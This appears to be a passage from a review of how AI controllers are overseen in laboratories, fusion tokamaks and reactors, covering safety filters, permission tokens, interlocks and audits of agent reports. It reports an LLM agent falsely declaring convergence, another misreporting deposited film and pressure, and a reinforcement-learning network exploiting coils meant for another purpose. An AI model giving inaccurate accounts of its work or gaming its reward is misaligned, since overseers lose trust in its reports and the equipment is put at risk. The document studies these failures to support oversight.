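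**Limits on the settings.** If an update would leave the trusted region around the best calibration, Gong and Hu's algorithm pulls it back inside. The algorithm is a proposal with a mathematical guarantee, but the controller can't directly observe the centre of the region, which moves as the hardware drifts. Engineers might set fixed limits around the last tested calibration. With a limit of 5 per cent on a pulse's amplitude, the agent could not correct a drift of 7 per cent, so a setting that reaches its limit should trigger an alarm. Google's agent clips its updates to keep learning stable, but this limits the size of each step and not the total distance, so many small steps can still move a setting a long way.

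The Willow team kept the original settings and retested them throughout each run as a comparison for the agent. An operator could also use a saved calibration as a fallback, though that use is an inference. In the drift experiment, the original settings performed worse because the hardware had changed, so a safer fallback would be the most recent settings to have passed a logical test. For sudden large changes, Gong and Hu propose restarting the offline calibration procedure, which would interrupt the computation that the agent was supposed to keep running.

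An operator can also freeze the agent by keeping its current means and setting the spreads to zero. This ends the experiments at once, and the operator should have minutes to act because the agent changes its means gradually over many epochs. Knowing when to act is harder, because a logical error can occur within microseconds without leaving any sign the operator could recognise. Restoring good settings afterwards does not repair the error, and there is no backup to reload because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state.

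For some computations, people can at least check the final answer. If a quantum computer factors a large number, an ordinary computer can quickly multiply the factors to confirm the result, as in Sha's sorting example. Many chemistry simulations have no such quick test, so confidence in their results would depend on how well the processor was calibrated throughout the run.

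## Language-model agents that calibrate laboratory instruments

The Willow agent chose numbers for gates that people had designed. A language-model agent can also write the calibration procedure. It picks a measurement, writes and runs the code, and uses the result to decide what to measure next. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent this job on a trapped-ion experiment at Duke University. Electric fields hold individual charged atoms in a vacuum, while lasers cool them, change their state and read it out. The laser frequencies, pulse lengths and voltages need regular calibration, and unchecked code could damage the apparatus.

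### A token for every request

The agent sends its requests to a program called the safety filter and never communicates with the hardware directly. The filter passes on only requests that have an authorisation token, a permit tied to the exact contents of the request. If the agent changes a number in a script, the script needs a new token.

For ordinary scripts, the filter issues tokens automatically:

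1. It scans the code for forbidden operations.
2. It runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer. The simulator lists every operation the script would send to the hardware, including each frequency, amplitude, voltage and digital pulse.
3. It compares each operation with limits that the operator has set for that particular device. If they are all within limits, it issues a token, which expires once used. If any value is outside them, it blocks the script.

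A person decides on any script that uses a device with no listed limits or that the simulator can't resolve. People also decide on sensitive actions, mainly those that could cause irreversible damage. They can issue tokens that cover a set number of uses, and can revoke a token at any time. The filter records every decision and every executed request in an append-only log.

The agent cannot operate some of the equipment at all. The filter blocks any script that operates the valve letting oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplies the atoms has its own power supply, which the agent is not connected to.

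The filter checks a script before it starts, whereas a Simplex monitor checks the machine while it runs. Automatic approval therefore suits scripts whose hardware operations are fixed in advance, as in all the calibrations at Duke, but not scripts whose next operation depends on a measurement taken partway through.

A gate can also fail by being too strict, as the safety layer in Bansal and colleagues' driving tests did when it braked for harmless obstacles. Wang and colleagues checked for this with 631 realistic calibration scripts on a second trapped-ion system, at the University of Maryland, and the filter approved them all. If those scripts are typical of normal work, the rate of false rejections is probably below 0.5 per cent. The team credits the filter's design, which doesn't use a language model to decide, so the same script and limits always produce the same decision. The trap held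 no ions during the test, so the test didn't show whether the scripts calibrate the system correctly.

### What the agent calibrated, and where it got stuck

At Duke, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and calibrated a calcium ion in five stages. The operator started each stage with a sentence or two and, for the first few stages, supplied facts such as the laser alignment and magnetic field strength.

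| Stage | Purpose | Result | Operator's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppler cooling | Slow the ion with laser light | Good enough for the later stages | None |
| Spectroscopy | Find the laser frequency that changes the ion's state | Frequency found and stored | None |
| Sideband cooling | Remove most of the remaining vibration | On average 0.20 and 0.45 quanta left in two modes | Take more data, fit whole curves, shorten the sequence |
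| Rabi flopping | Find the pulse length that flips the state | 4.97 microseconds | None |
| Ramsey measurement | Find how long the ion keeps its quantum phase | 904 microseconds | None |

When the operator asked for faster cooling, the agent replaced its pulsed method with a continuous one and cut the sequence from about 80 milliseconds to 19, with a similar final result.

In the next, harder task, the agent had to correct for the 60-hertz magnetic field from mains electricity, which disturbs the ion. It had to measure the disturbance through the ion and cancel it with a coil driven by a separate waveform generator. The simulator did not cover the generator, so the agent needed tokens from a person to send it commands. The signal first collapsed after about 180 microseconds without the cancelling field, whereas the ion kept its phase for about 1,480 microseconds with it.

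The team checked this result by switching the coil off and starting every measurement at the same point in the mains cycle, which avoids the disturbance without cancelling it. This method gave about 1,500 microseconds, close to the agent's figure.

The agent needed repeated help to reach this result. It kept adjusting the overall strength and delay of the cancelling waveform, although the coil and amplifier shifted each frequency by a different amount, so no single delay could cancel them all. It declared several times that the process had converged. The operator had to steer it towards correcting each frequency separately, and also caught faulty curve fits that would have overstated the improvement.

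Afterwards, the team asked the model the same technical questions in fresh conversations, and it answered correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had the knowledge but did not recognise when its approach was exhausted. They caution that this explanation rests on one campaign and particular versions of the model. They plan to add a supervising agent that tracks the goal without getting absorbed in the details. They have not yet run a planned side-by-side comparison of the agent's calibrations with the laboratory's own.

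### Three other ways to limit an agent

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write recipes for a sputtering system, a machine that knocks atoms off a target so that they settle on a surface as a thin film. The recipes were for X-ray mirrors made of alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon. The machine's control software limits what the agent can request according to its access key, which can allow it to read the machine's state, to submit recipes as well, or to operate devices directly too. During the experiments, the agent's key let it read the state and submit recipes but not operate devices directly. Unlike the automatic tokens at Duke, which each cover a single request, the key grants a whole class of actions in advance.

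Lightfall is a control platform for beamlines, the experimental stations around a synchrotron (a ring-shaped accelerator whose electrons give off X-rays). It has been in testing at one beamline of the Advanced Light Source in California since early 2026. Its agent can run scans and build new control panels while the software is running. Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues (2026) state in *Lightfall* that equipment and people are protected by the motor controllers and by independent radiation and access systems, not by the agent or its tools. These protections block unsafe commands whether a person or an AI sends them. Lightfall's own confirmations and logs are meant to reduce mistakes and to establish responsibility afterwards.

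The Accelerator Assistant works on the ring itself at the same facility. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the control system has more than 230,000 process variables, which are individual readings and settings. Losing the electron beam interrupts experiments on more than 40 beamlines, usually for at least 30 minutes. The assistant therefore writes a complete plan before it acts, and operators must approve anything that changes a setting.

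| | Sputtering system | Lightfall | Accelerator Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Set by the agent's access key; the control software rechecks every command | Set by the user's login; a person confirms large motor moves and destructive steps such as aborting and resetting a scan | Free to read and analyse; an operator approves all changes to settings |
| Logs | Recipes, machine logs and a notebook that records who changed what and when | Every tool call, with its values and the user's identity | Plans, code, results and logs from every run |
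| Interlocks | The same ones that apply to the operator's panel | In the motor controllers and separate safety systems | The control system's usual constraints on operators |
| Reported results | Error in layer spacing cut from 20% to 0.79% | An autonomous scan, and 10 to 20 requests for control panels | A scan of the ring's magnets, with preparation cut from hours to minutes |

The evidence for Lightfall is the most limited. Its developers describe the panel sessions as informal, and a developer was present at each one to step in if necessary. The developers also say that nobody has yet established, under adversarial testing, when the agent can be trusted to act unattended.

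Hellert and colleagues report one worked example of the Accelerator Assistant. A user asked it to open and close the gaps of adjustable magnets while measuring the size of the electron beam, to see whether opening and closing affected the beam differently. The assistant looked up the range of each gap over the previous three days, wrote the script, ran the scan and plotted the results, which showed no significant difference. A scan of one magnet has about 60 steps, so operators approve the script rather than each movement.

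Hellert and colleagues say that preparation time fell a hundredfold, from several hours to a few minutes, but they give no timed comparison. The measurement itself takes about an hour either way. If preparation fell from five hours to three minutes, the whole job would take about an hour instead of six, about a sixfold reduction.

### Fermilab's advice

Fermilab, the particle-physics laboratory near Chicago, is more cautious about language models. In *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*, Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026) advise staff to treat all language-model output as suggestions that need human oversight and testing, and to put any code the models write through version control and peer review. They want language models to support daily work, not to act as autonomous agents.

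The same memo proposes much other automation, including PID controllers that tune themselves, so the caution is specific to language models. It is a planning document and reports no trial showing that suggestions are safer than limited control.

The Accelerator Assistant follows this advice most closely, because an operator approves every change. Duke's system lets a program approve ordinary scripts, and the sputtering agent could start its own recipes. But Google's operators complained about the effort of vetting each cooling recommendation, and an agent that runs thousands of small calibrations would create the same problem.

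However, one of the sputtering runs shows that a person in the room can catch a problem by using information the agent lacks. Sputtering needs a glowing electrical discharge, and on the second attempt at the first recipe the discharge never started. The agent could not detect this because the power-supply reading it received was out of date. Penkov saw that there was no discharge and ordered the run stopped.

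### Within every limit and still wrong

All four designs assume that safety should depend on the software and hardware below the agent. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), based on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron in Illinois, advises developers not to rely on the agent to enforce physical safety boundaries. If the equipment's own controls don't enforce them, the tools the agent calls must.

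The case for such limits is strong where engineers can express the danger as a number. A motor's travel limit works no matter how persuasive or confused the agent is, and engineers can test it without understanding the language model. None of the four papers reports that an agent damaged equipment, but the trials were short, and Penkov and colleagues do not claim that their protections would withstand deliberate misuse.

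Limits on commands can also become outdated as the hardware drifts. If an amplifier's gain rises by 20 per cent, a command at the permitted maximum produces 20 per cent more output than the engineers intended, but a simulator that only lists commands doesn't show the increase.

Even correct limits do not make a calibration correct. The sputtering experiment shows this most clearly. The target was a repeating pair of layers 6.85 nanometres thick in total. The agent worked out how long to deposit each material from rates in the laboratory's records:

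- carbon: 133.43 s × 0.0403 nm/s = 5.38 nm
- ruthenium: 31.26 s × 0.0471 nm/s = 1.47 nm

The arithmetic was right, and the recipe passed the software's checks with no warnings. But the carbon was now building up about 30 per cent faster than the recorded rate. The first mirror's layer pairs averaged 8.25 nanometres, 20 per cent too thick. A second mirror made from the same recipe was almost identical, which suggested a systematic error.

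The agent corrected the recipe after receiving the measured thicknesses. It assumed that each deposit had a short dead time before material began to build up:

thickness = r(t − t₀),

where r is the deposition rate, t the time allowed and t₀ the dead time. Its estimates for carbon were 0.05516 nanometres a second and 6.07 seconds, so it cut the carbon time to 103.55 seconds:

0.05516 × (103.55 − 6.07) = 5.38 nm.

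The next mirror was within 2.26 per cent of the target, and a second correction reduced the error to 0.79 per cent. Both results were within the 3 per cent threshold that the researchers had set before the experiments.

The software's checks missed two other faults. The operator forgot to load the glass for one recipe, which ran to completion on an empty holder. The ruthenium base layer under each mirror came out about 13 nanometres thick instead of 19.7. The agent kept the same deposition time for that layer even after measurements showed it was too thin, and the experiments ended before anyone could test a correction.

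Measurements outside the agent's control exposed all of these errors. The researchers measured the mirrors with X-rays and entered the results themselves, and the agent's account could not alter them. This gave the mirrors an independent check, which the 27 °C room lacked.

The team planned to use a human-written recipe as a comparison but never ran it, so the study cannot show whether a person would have done better. The paper discloses that Penkov owns the company that sells the control software. It also lists 16 defects found during the work, half of them in that software, its settings or its link to the agent.

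*Vibe Calibration* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that calibrated 108 of the 112 qubits in a quantum processor. This took 4.7 hours, compared with an estimated 18 to 24 hours for an expert. The system stored a new value only if the fitted curve matched the data closely, with an R² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match).

The qubits' median dephasing time, a measure of how long they keep their quantum phase, was 7.9 microseconds under the agent's settings and 14.4 under the expert's. The expert had tuned each qubit to the point where magnetic noise affects it least, while the agent had stopped near that point. A curve measured there can still have a high R², which measures how well the curve fits the data, not whether the qubit is at its best setting. In a separate comparison on 16 of the qubits, Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in dephasing,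 so the size of the gap may depend on how the two calibrations were run.

The location of the acceptance rule also matters, because an agent can misapply an instruction in its prompt, whereas separate software could block a failing value from being stored. In *Self-Specializing Vision-Language Transmon Chip Calibration in a Physics-Grounded Environment* (2026), an agent calibrates a simulated quantum chip under a similar rule, which is written in its prompt. Under this rule, the agent should trust fits with an R² of at least 0.9 and avoid accepting those below 0.5 unless it needs a justified fallback.

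At Lightfall's beamline, the agent connected a control on a new panel to the wrong device without flagging any doubt. Motor limits would have kept that device within its range, but they could not have revealed the mistake. A scientist noticed and corrected it.

In a laboratory, mistakes like these usually ruin a sample or waste a few hours. They become a safety problem if the agent calibrates a sensor that an interlock or a runtime monitor relies on, like the thermometer in the 27 °C room.

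### Whether the agent's reasons help an auditor

Unlike most self-tuning controllers, language-model agents leave a written account of what they did and why. Penkov and colleagues found errors in their agent's reports. After the first run, the agent claimed that part of the base layer had been deposited, when there was no film at all. In another report, it wrongly said the gas had reached the pressure needed to start the discharge. Neither error made it into a recipe. The reports alone would have misled an auditor about what the machine did, but the machine's logs and the empty glass showed what had happened.

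Part of the problem was the information the agent received. The sputtering system's software replied to a command as soon as it accepted it, before carrying it out. In one case it accepted a wrongly formatted command and then discarded it, so a power supply stayed off while the agent thought it was on. An honest report based on such a reply would still be wrong. Penkov and colleagues recommend reading the device's state after every command. A lost connection needs the same care, because the machine may have carried out a command even if its reply never arrived.

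Du and colleagues make the same distinction. In their scheme, an agent's account does not authorise an action or certify that it is complete. Separate records must show who approved the action, what the equipment did, and whether a later measurement confirmed the result.

Within those bounds, written reasons can be useful. The machine's log shows that the carbon time fell from 133.43 to 103.55 seconds, but not why. The agent's formula gives the reason, and an auditor can repeat the calculation without knowing what went on inside the model. Before the last mirror, the agent also predicted a layer spacing between 6.78 and 6.92 nanometres, and the measured value was 6.80. Such a prediction is better evidence than an explanation written after the measurement, because it could have turned out wrong.

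An auditor can compare the Accelerator Assistant plan that an operator approved with the code that ran and the settings that changed. Any mismatch is a reason to investigate, even if the measurement looks normal.

The reasons an agent gives are least reliable as a guide to what it has overlooked. When the Lightfall agent matched the scientist's names for motors to devices, it marked one doubtful match for checking but gave no warning about another that was wrong. The sputtering agent never mentioned that the layer spacing changed from the bottom of each mirror to the top, although the data it received showed this. The Duke agent's claims that the process had converged were wrong, though sincere as far as anyone can tell. An auditor who checks only the points an agent raises will miss errors of this kind.

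None of these papers tests whether an agent's explanations improve an audit. Testing this would require an experiment in which some auditors receive only the machine logs, others receive the logs and the explanations, and both groups look for faults that the researchers planted. The explanations might help auditors find faults faster, or they might lead them to accept a bad calibration.

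## Fusion plasmas: control too fast for a person to follow

An operator can read a laboratory agent's script before it runs, but nobody can approve each command that holds a fusion plasma in place, because the plasma can hit the wall within milliseconds of a mistake. People oversee these controllers mainly between runs, by studying the records and changing the controller before the next run. This suits today's experiments, which usually last seconds, but a power plant would have to keep running without these breaks.

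### Milliseconds to lose a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles. Each run is called a discharge or a shot. The controller reads magnetic sensors around the vessel, compares the plasma's current, position and shape with their targets, and sets the voltages on a group of coils. Conventionally, engineers calculate the coil currents in advance and add PID loops to correct errors.

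A plasma with a tall cross-section holds its heat better but is vertically unstable. If it moves slightly up or down, the field pushes it further the same way. Without control, a small displacement z₀ grows as

z(t) = z₀e^(γt),

where γ is the growth rate. One plasma on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, had a growth rate of about 1,400 per second. At that rate a displacement of 1 millimetre reaches 5 centimetres in ln(50)/1,400 seconds, or 2.8 milliseconds. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a signal. A less elongated plasma on the same machine had a growth rate of 150 per second, which would still allow only 26 milliseconds.

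If the plasma strikes the wall, it can collapse in a "disruption", and the sudden electromagnetic forces can damage the vessel. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that 95 of 251 recent discharges on that machine, which the Chinese company ENN runs, ended in disruption. Loss of vertical control accounted for 77 per cent of the causes they identified.

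### The 2022 experiment at TCV

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced the TCV tokamak's nested control loops with one neural network. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained it entirely in a simulator. The network used magnetic measurements and targets to compute voltage commands for all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. Even at that speed, the most unstable plasma's drift could grow by 15 per cent between commands.

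Each discharge began under a conventional controller, which handed over to the network at a set time. In a basic test lasting about a second, the average error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 centimetres, within the goal of 2. The network also held two plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds. Its weights did not change after training.

The designers made the reward as unspecific as possible so that the network could find its own method. They enforced operating limits, such as a maximum coil current, by stopping the simulation whenever the network broke one. The network learned to stay within the limits, but this is weaker protection than a device that blocks any command that would break them.

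### What later controllers have done on real machines

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a different problem, tearing instabilities, on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. These instabilities break and reconnect magnetic field lines inside the plasma, which lets heat escape.

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) brought learned magnetic control to DIII-D. Their network sends commands to 18 coils every 0.25 milliseconds. It replaces the PID shape controller and the software that normally works out the plasma's outline from sensor readings. A separate vertical-position loop, which runs five times faster, can stay on beneath it. In one discharge the team switched that loop off partway through, and the network's control did not get worse.

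Sorokin, Stokolesov and Granovskiy (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, turned to plasma shapes that change during the discharge. They hid a random 30 per cent of the magnetic sensors in each training run so that one network could cope with missing sensors without a backup controller. This method handles missing readings but not false ones like those in the 27 °C room.

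Two projects have put learned controllers on EXL-50U. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a network controls the plasma current and position through the central coil and five pairs of outer coils. Computing its output takes longer than the fast vertical loop allows, so the team left the vertical-stability coils to a PID controller. Xing and colleagues used a network to control those coils. They describe a basic network that takes one number, the vertical displacement, and returns one voltage. An engineer could therefore plot its output for every input as a single curve, which is impossible for a network with more than a hundred inputs.

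| Machine and task | Result on the machine | Result in simulation only |
|---|---|---|
| DIII-D, fixed shape | Control for up to 3 seconds; average shape error mostly under 1.2 cm for one of the later networks | None needed for the claim |
| DIII-D, changing shape | Two manoeuvres | Average shape error of 2.01 cm on a fixed shape it had not trained on |
| EXL-50U, current and position | Discharges of up to 650 milliseconds under the network | Network training |
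| EXL-50U, vertical position | More than ten takeovers; typical error of 1 to 5 mm in seven of them | Faster settling than PID, but about twice the time-weighted error |
| EAST, building up the plasma | None | 58% of 1,024 test runs held the final shape to the end |

The EXL-50U comparison with PID is fair but limited. In each of seven discharges, Xing and colleagues scored PID for 100 milliseconds and then the network for the next 100. The two were about equally accurate, and the network used less coil voltage every time. But the network always went second, so the two never controlled the same plasma at the same moment.

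Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) report the results for EAST, a tokamak in Hefei, in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*. They present their controller as a tool for planning discharges and say it is not accurate enough for real-time use.

### How DIII-D arranges its learned controllers

These were mostly separate demonstrations. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe a common framework called PACMAN, which has run at least nine different predictors and controllers on the machine. Data pass through it in one direction, in four stages:

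1. The input stage collects measurements and checks them for faults, such as a temperature that isn't above zero or a reading that is too old.
2. The models, usually neural networks, turn the measurements into predictions or proposed commands.
3. The controllers turn the models' outputs into requests to the machine's heating, gas and magnetic systems.
4. The output stage looks for conflicting requests, applies minimum and maximum values, and passes the result to lower-level software.

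Models cannot exchange data with each other, and neither can controllers. If two parts need to communicate, the designers treat them as one. This rules out hidden dependencies within a stage, and an engineer investigating a bad command can trace it back stage by stage.

How much of the decision is learned varies a great deal between applications.

| Task | Learned part | What turns it into a command | Cycle or time target |
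|---|---|---|---|
| Hold pressure and keep heat in the core | Four networks that choose heating powers | Arithmetic that divides the power among the beams | 50 ms |
| Avoid tearing instabilities | Estimated probability of an instability | Fixed thresholds | Under 10 ms |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Estimated strength of the waves | A proportional formula | About 5 ms |
| Shape temperature, density and rotation profiles | A simplified description of the plasma | An optimiser that respects actuator limits | 20 ms |
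| Predict bursts at the plasma's edge | Estimated probability of a burst | A separate control program | 2 ms |

The tearing controller is the easiest to oversee. When the estimated probability of a tearing instability passes 10 per cent, the controller turns one microwave source to the place where the instability would form. At 20 per cent it turns a second source, and so on. People can't interpret the network that estimates the probability, but they can check the log to see whether the sources moved when they should have.

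A person has less to check in the controller with the 50-millisecond cycle. It is meant to make the plasma's pressure follow a target and to create a transport barrier, a layer inside the plasma that slows the escape of heat. Every cycle, one network assesses the state of the barrier, and the result determines which of three other networks sets the power of the microwaves and of two groups of particle beams. The calculation takes 0.8 milliseconds, so the computer could run a much shorter cycle. The 50-millisecond cycle is enough because pressure and heat respond slowly, while separate fast loops hold the plasma in position. But 50 milliseconds is only a quarter of a person's reaction time.

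Rothstein and colleagues call this "full ML control", subject to hard-coded limits on the actuators. The output stage clamps beam and microwave power, gas valve voltages, microwave mirror angles and the currents in some of the coils. Downstream software applies many of the same limits again and may also reject a request for total beam power outright, much as the machine's operators may tell an experimenter that a plan isn't feasible.

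These limits have the same gap as those on the laboratory agents. A network that misjudges the barrier could command the wrong mixture of heating for the rest of the discharge without exceeding any limit.

PACMAN responds to faults by not acting. If an essential measurement fails, the controller that needs it issues no command for that cycle. If two controllers request different actions from the same actuator, PACMAN carries out neither and warns the operators. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and they suggest adding a planned shutdown sequence as a default. This would bring PACMAN closer to Simplex, where a trusted controller takes over.

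### What stays fixed during a discharge

The networks in the 50-millisecond controller cannot learn while the plasma is running. Engineers train them beforehand and convert them into ordinary program code with fixed weights. However, the controller has three heating networks, and the active one can change every cycle. An investigator therefore needs a record of which network was active in each cycle, as well as a copy of the weights.

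The detector for waves driven by fast particles is easier to alter. Operators load its weights as tables through the control system's interface, so they can try another version during an experimental session or retrain it between sessions. Retraining it within a discharge is possible in principle, but PACMAN does not do this. Operators can also choose the gain in the formula that converts the detector's output into beam power. As at the Yokkaichi chemical plant, an auditor has to know which version ran when.

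Each of Subbotin and colleagues' networks is also valid for only one arrangement of the coil wiring. Staff at DIII-D can reconnect the coils between discharges, usually to produce a different plasma shape, so an unchanged network can be wrong for the next discharge.

EAST has a controller that retunes itself during the discharge. According to Xing and colleagues, a neural network there estimates how the plasma is responding, and the system uses the estimate to adjust the gains of a conventional vertical controller. They kept their own network frozen on EXL-50U. In one discharge, it held the plasma steady while the plasma current was nearly constant, but control got visibly worse when the current began to fall, because the plasma no longer behaved like the one in training. As a remedy, they suggest identifying the plasma's properties during or between discharges.

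### The coils that were meant for something else

During the TCV project, a network kept the plasma stable by using coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, but this put the machine under mechanical strain. The physicists in Lausanne were surprised that the method worked, but asked the team never to use it again because they feared it would eventually break something. The team took those coils away from the network and retrained it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, retells the story from a 2023 interview with Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders at DeepMind.

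The physicists who ran the machine objected, although the training software had raised no alarm. Riedmiller does not say what evidence they had. They may have seen unusual currents in the discharge records or measured the strain directly. He says a human engineer would have known not to use the coils that way, which suggests the physicists relied more on their knowledge of the machine than on an instrument reading. He describes a fear of future damage and mentions no breakage.

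The reward did not exclude the behaviour because nobody had thought to add a rule against it. Even a careful designer would have found such a rule hard to express, because a reward can only penalise what the simulation calculates. Degrave and colleagues describe a simulator that calculates currents, magnetic fields and the plasma's movement, and their description does not include mechanical stress. The loose reward let the network find new methods, including this one.

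Limits on individual coil currents may not be enough either. The force between two coils is proportional to the product of their currents. Suppose each coil may carry up to 5 kiloamperes, and normal operation uses 5 in one and 1 in the other. If a network raises the second to 5, the force is five times as large, although both coils are within their limits. (This is an illustration; the forces at TCV are not public.)

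Removing the coils from the network's control was crude but dependable, because a network cannot misuse an actuator it isn't connected to. It also prevented the network from using the coils legitimately. Adishchev and colleagues use a more selective rule in their EAST simulation. They want the central coils to drive the plasma current and not to shape the plasma, so they end a training run if the currents in those coils differ too much. The network still controls the coils but learns to use them as intended. As with the limits at TCV, this works only as far as the training carries over to the real machine.

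### Review between discharges

The TCV physicists could object and have the network retrained because the experiment stops after every discharge. On a pulsed machine, people can review each discharge and start the next one when they are ready. PACMAN reports which inputs failed so that staff can repair them between discharges.

Experimenters can also limit how much of a discharge a new controller handles. On DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues tested theirs at the end of discharges run for other research programmes. On EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues' network controlled the plasma for a set period before the standard system took over again. If a network fails in such a test, the experimenters lose the end of one discharge and the plasma may disrupt, which is already a risk on these machines.

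Subbotin and colleagues' results show what review can achieve. In an early session, a network held the centre of the plasma in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The records showed that this happened because the plasma was under higher pressure than in training and the network was producing 15 per cent less total coil current. For the next session, the team changed how the simulator represented pressure, and the new networks kept the shape under control as the heating varied. These networks had also trained on a different reference discharge, so the simulator change may not fully explain the improvement.

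Even on an experiment, review comes after the event, so it can prevent a second failure but not the first. It can also miss problems. A three-second discharge at 4,000 cycles a second contains 12,000 sets of commands, so reviewers examine plots of only a few quantities, and they tend to choose those related to the experiment's goal. In the TCV case, a plot of the plasma's position would have made the discharge look successful.

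### A plant that does not stop

A power plant would run for long periods without the regular pause. The controller would have to carry on without a faulty sensor until someone could repair it, and engineers would have to replace an outdated network while the plasma was burning or leave it in charge. Strain that is harmless over a few seconds could fatigue the coils before anyone inspected them.

The tests were also very short. The longest stretch of learned magnetic control in the table above is the three seconds reported by Subbotin and colleagues, and a day of continuous operation is 28,800 times as long. Slow drift in sensors or power supplies would hardly show in three seconds.

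Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a power plant could make up for some of this by operating in a much narrower range than an experiment. Designers would define normal operation by the conditions the network had trained on. If the plasma left that range, the plant would treat it as a failure and trigger machine protection automatically. This replaces human review with a runtime monitor, with the advantage that engineers can state the boundary in advance.

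It is hard to tell when the plasma has left the training range, because the range includes temperatures and other internal properties that, according to the same paper, operators can rarely measure in real time. A power plant would have fewer instruments than an experiment, because thick shielding and the blanket, the layer that captures the reaction's energy, take up the space around the plasma. The boundary may also be too strict, since some of the DIII-D networks kept working outside their training range, though less accurately.

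Shutting down is itself a control problem. Operators cannot just switch off the coils, because an uncontrolled plasma moves into the wall. They have to reduce the plasma's current gradually while holding it in position, and the frozen network on EXL-50U did worst in this phase. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) describes early work on using machine learning to plan this rampdown. In a Simplex arrangement, the fallback would have to manage the rampdown from wherever the network had left the plasma.

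## Nuclear reactor controllers built to be readable

When a fission reactor adjusts its output to follow electricity demand, it changes over minutes and hours, not milliseconds. Its staff therefore have time to examine what the controller is doing, but they can do so only if the controller is interpretable, meaning that a trained person can predict its decisions and trace them to physical quantities. Two recent projects have taken different approaches to this, both only in simulation. One builds a network whose internal structure follows the physics of the reactor, and the other offers test results instead of a readable mechanism.

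### A network that imitates an optimiser

Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, trained a network to help adjust a pressurised water reactor's power to match demand. Two of the three work for the reactor supplier Framatome. Boron in the cooling water absorbs neutrons and slows the reaction, and the controller either adds boron or dilutes it with clean water.

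As power changes, it can shift towards the top or bottom of the core. Engineers measure the imbalance as the axial offset:

AO = (P(top) − P(bottom)) / (P(top) + P(bottom)).

In the study, the offset had to stay within 5 percentage points of a reference value at all times. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, makes this harder because it builds up and decays over hours.

The network learned from an existing model predictive controller. Once a minute, the controller's optimiser runs a model of the reactor and plans the next 30 minutes in three ten-minute blocks. It looks for the flows of boron or clean water that keep the offset closest to its reference without breaking the limit. The team collected about 80,000 of the optimiser's decisions from 260 simulated runs of 48 hours and trained the network to reproduce them. They then added 100 runs in which the optimiser supplied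 the correct decisions for situations that the network's own actions had produced.

An ordinary network would mix all 52 inputs from its first layer. This one sorts them into three groups, and a separate small network, called an encoder, summarises each group as a list of numbers:

- 14 slow variables (iodine, xenon and boron) become 14 numbers.
- 8 fast variables, including the power in six parts of the core and the position of the control rods, become 12 numbers.
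- 30 external values that the controller knows in advance, such as power demand, become 38 numbers.

A final network combines the 64 numbers into a command. The groups can interact only at this stage, so an engineer can trace each number to the group of physical variables it came from.

The team tested each design on 1,000 simulated 48-hour runs, first with the network in sole control and then with it only giving the optimiser a starting guess.

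| Design | Average gap from the optimiser's commands | Cost (optimiser = 1) | Runs within the limit, network alone | Runs within the limit, network as starting guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder, 64 numbers | 0.80% | 1.12 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Shared encoder, 128 numbers | 0.98% | 1.15 | 92.2% | 99.6% |
| Separate encoders | 0.78% | 1.08 | 97.8% | 100% |
| Separate encoders, trained to avoid overlapping numbers | 0.68% | 1.07 | 95.3% | 100% |

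Separating the groups did not reduce performance. The plain version broke the limit in 22 runs, against 59 for the shared encoder of the same size, a gap too large for the choice of test runs to explain. But the paper gives one figure per design and doesn't show how much the result would vary if the team trained the same design again.

Judging a controller by how well it imitates the optimiser can be misleading. The version in the last row matched the optimiser most closely, but it broke the limit in 47 runs, more than twice as many as the plain version.

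### What the structure explains

The team measured how strongly the commands respond to small changes in each input, averaged over many situations. Boron concentration and the fast variables accounted for most of the response. This agrees with the physics, because the commands act directly on the boron, and the optimiser's cost function and limit depend only on the fast variables. With a shared encoder, the influence was spread over many internal numbers and was much harder to interpret.

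An engineer could use such a map to catch a badly trained network, much as the BCOOLER team caught early networks that ignored the settings they were meant to choose. But the map averages over many situations, so it doesn't predict the command in any one of them. In one failure the paper illustrates, power was rising about 15 hours into the run when a last-minute change required the reactor to reduce it quickly, and the network let the offset pass its limit. The map doesn't show that this would happen, so although people can trace the network's output to physical quantities, they still can't predict it.

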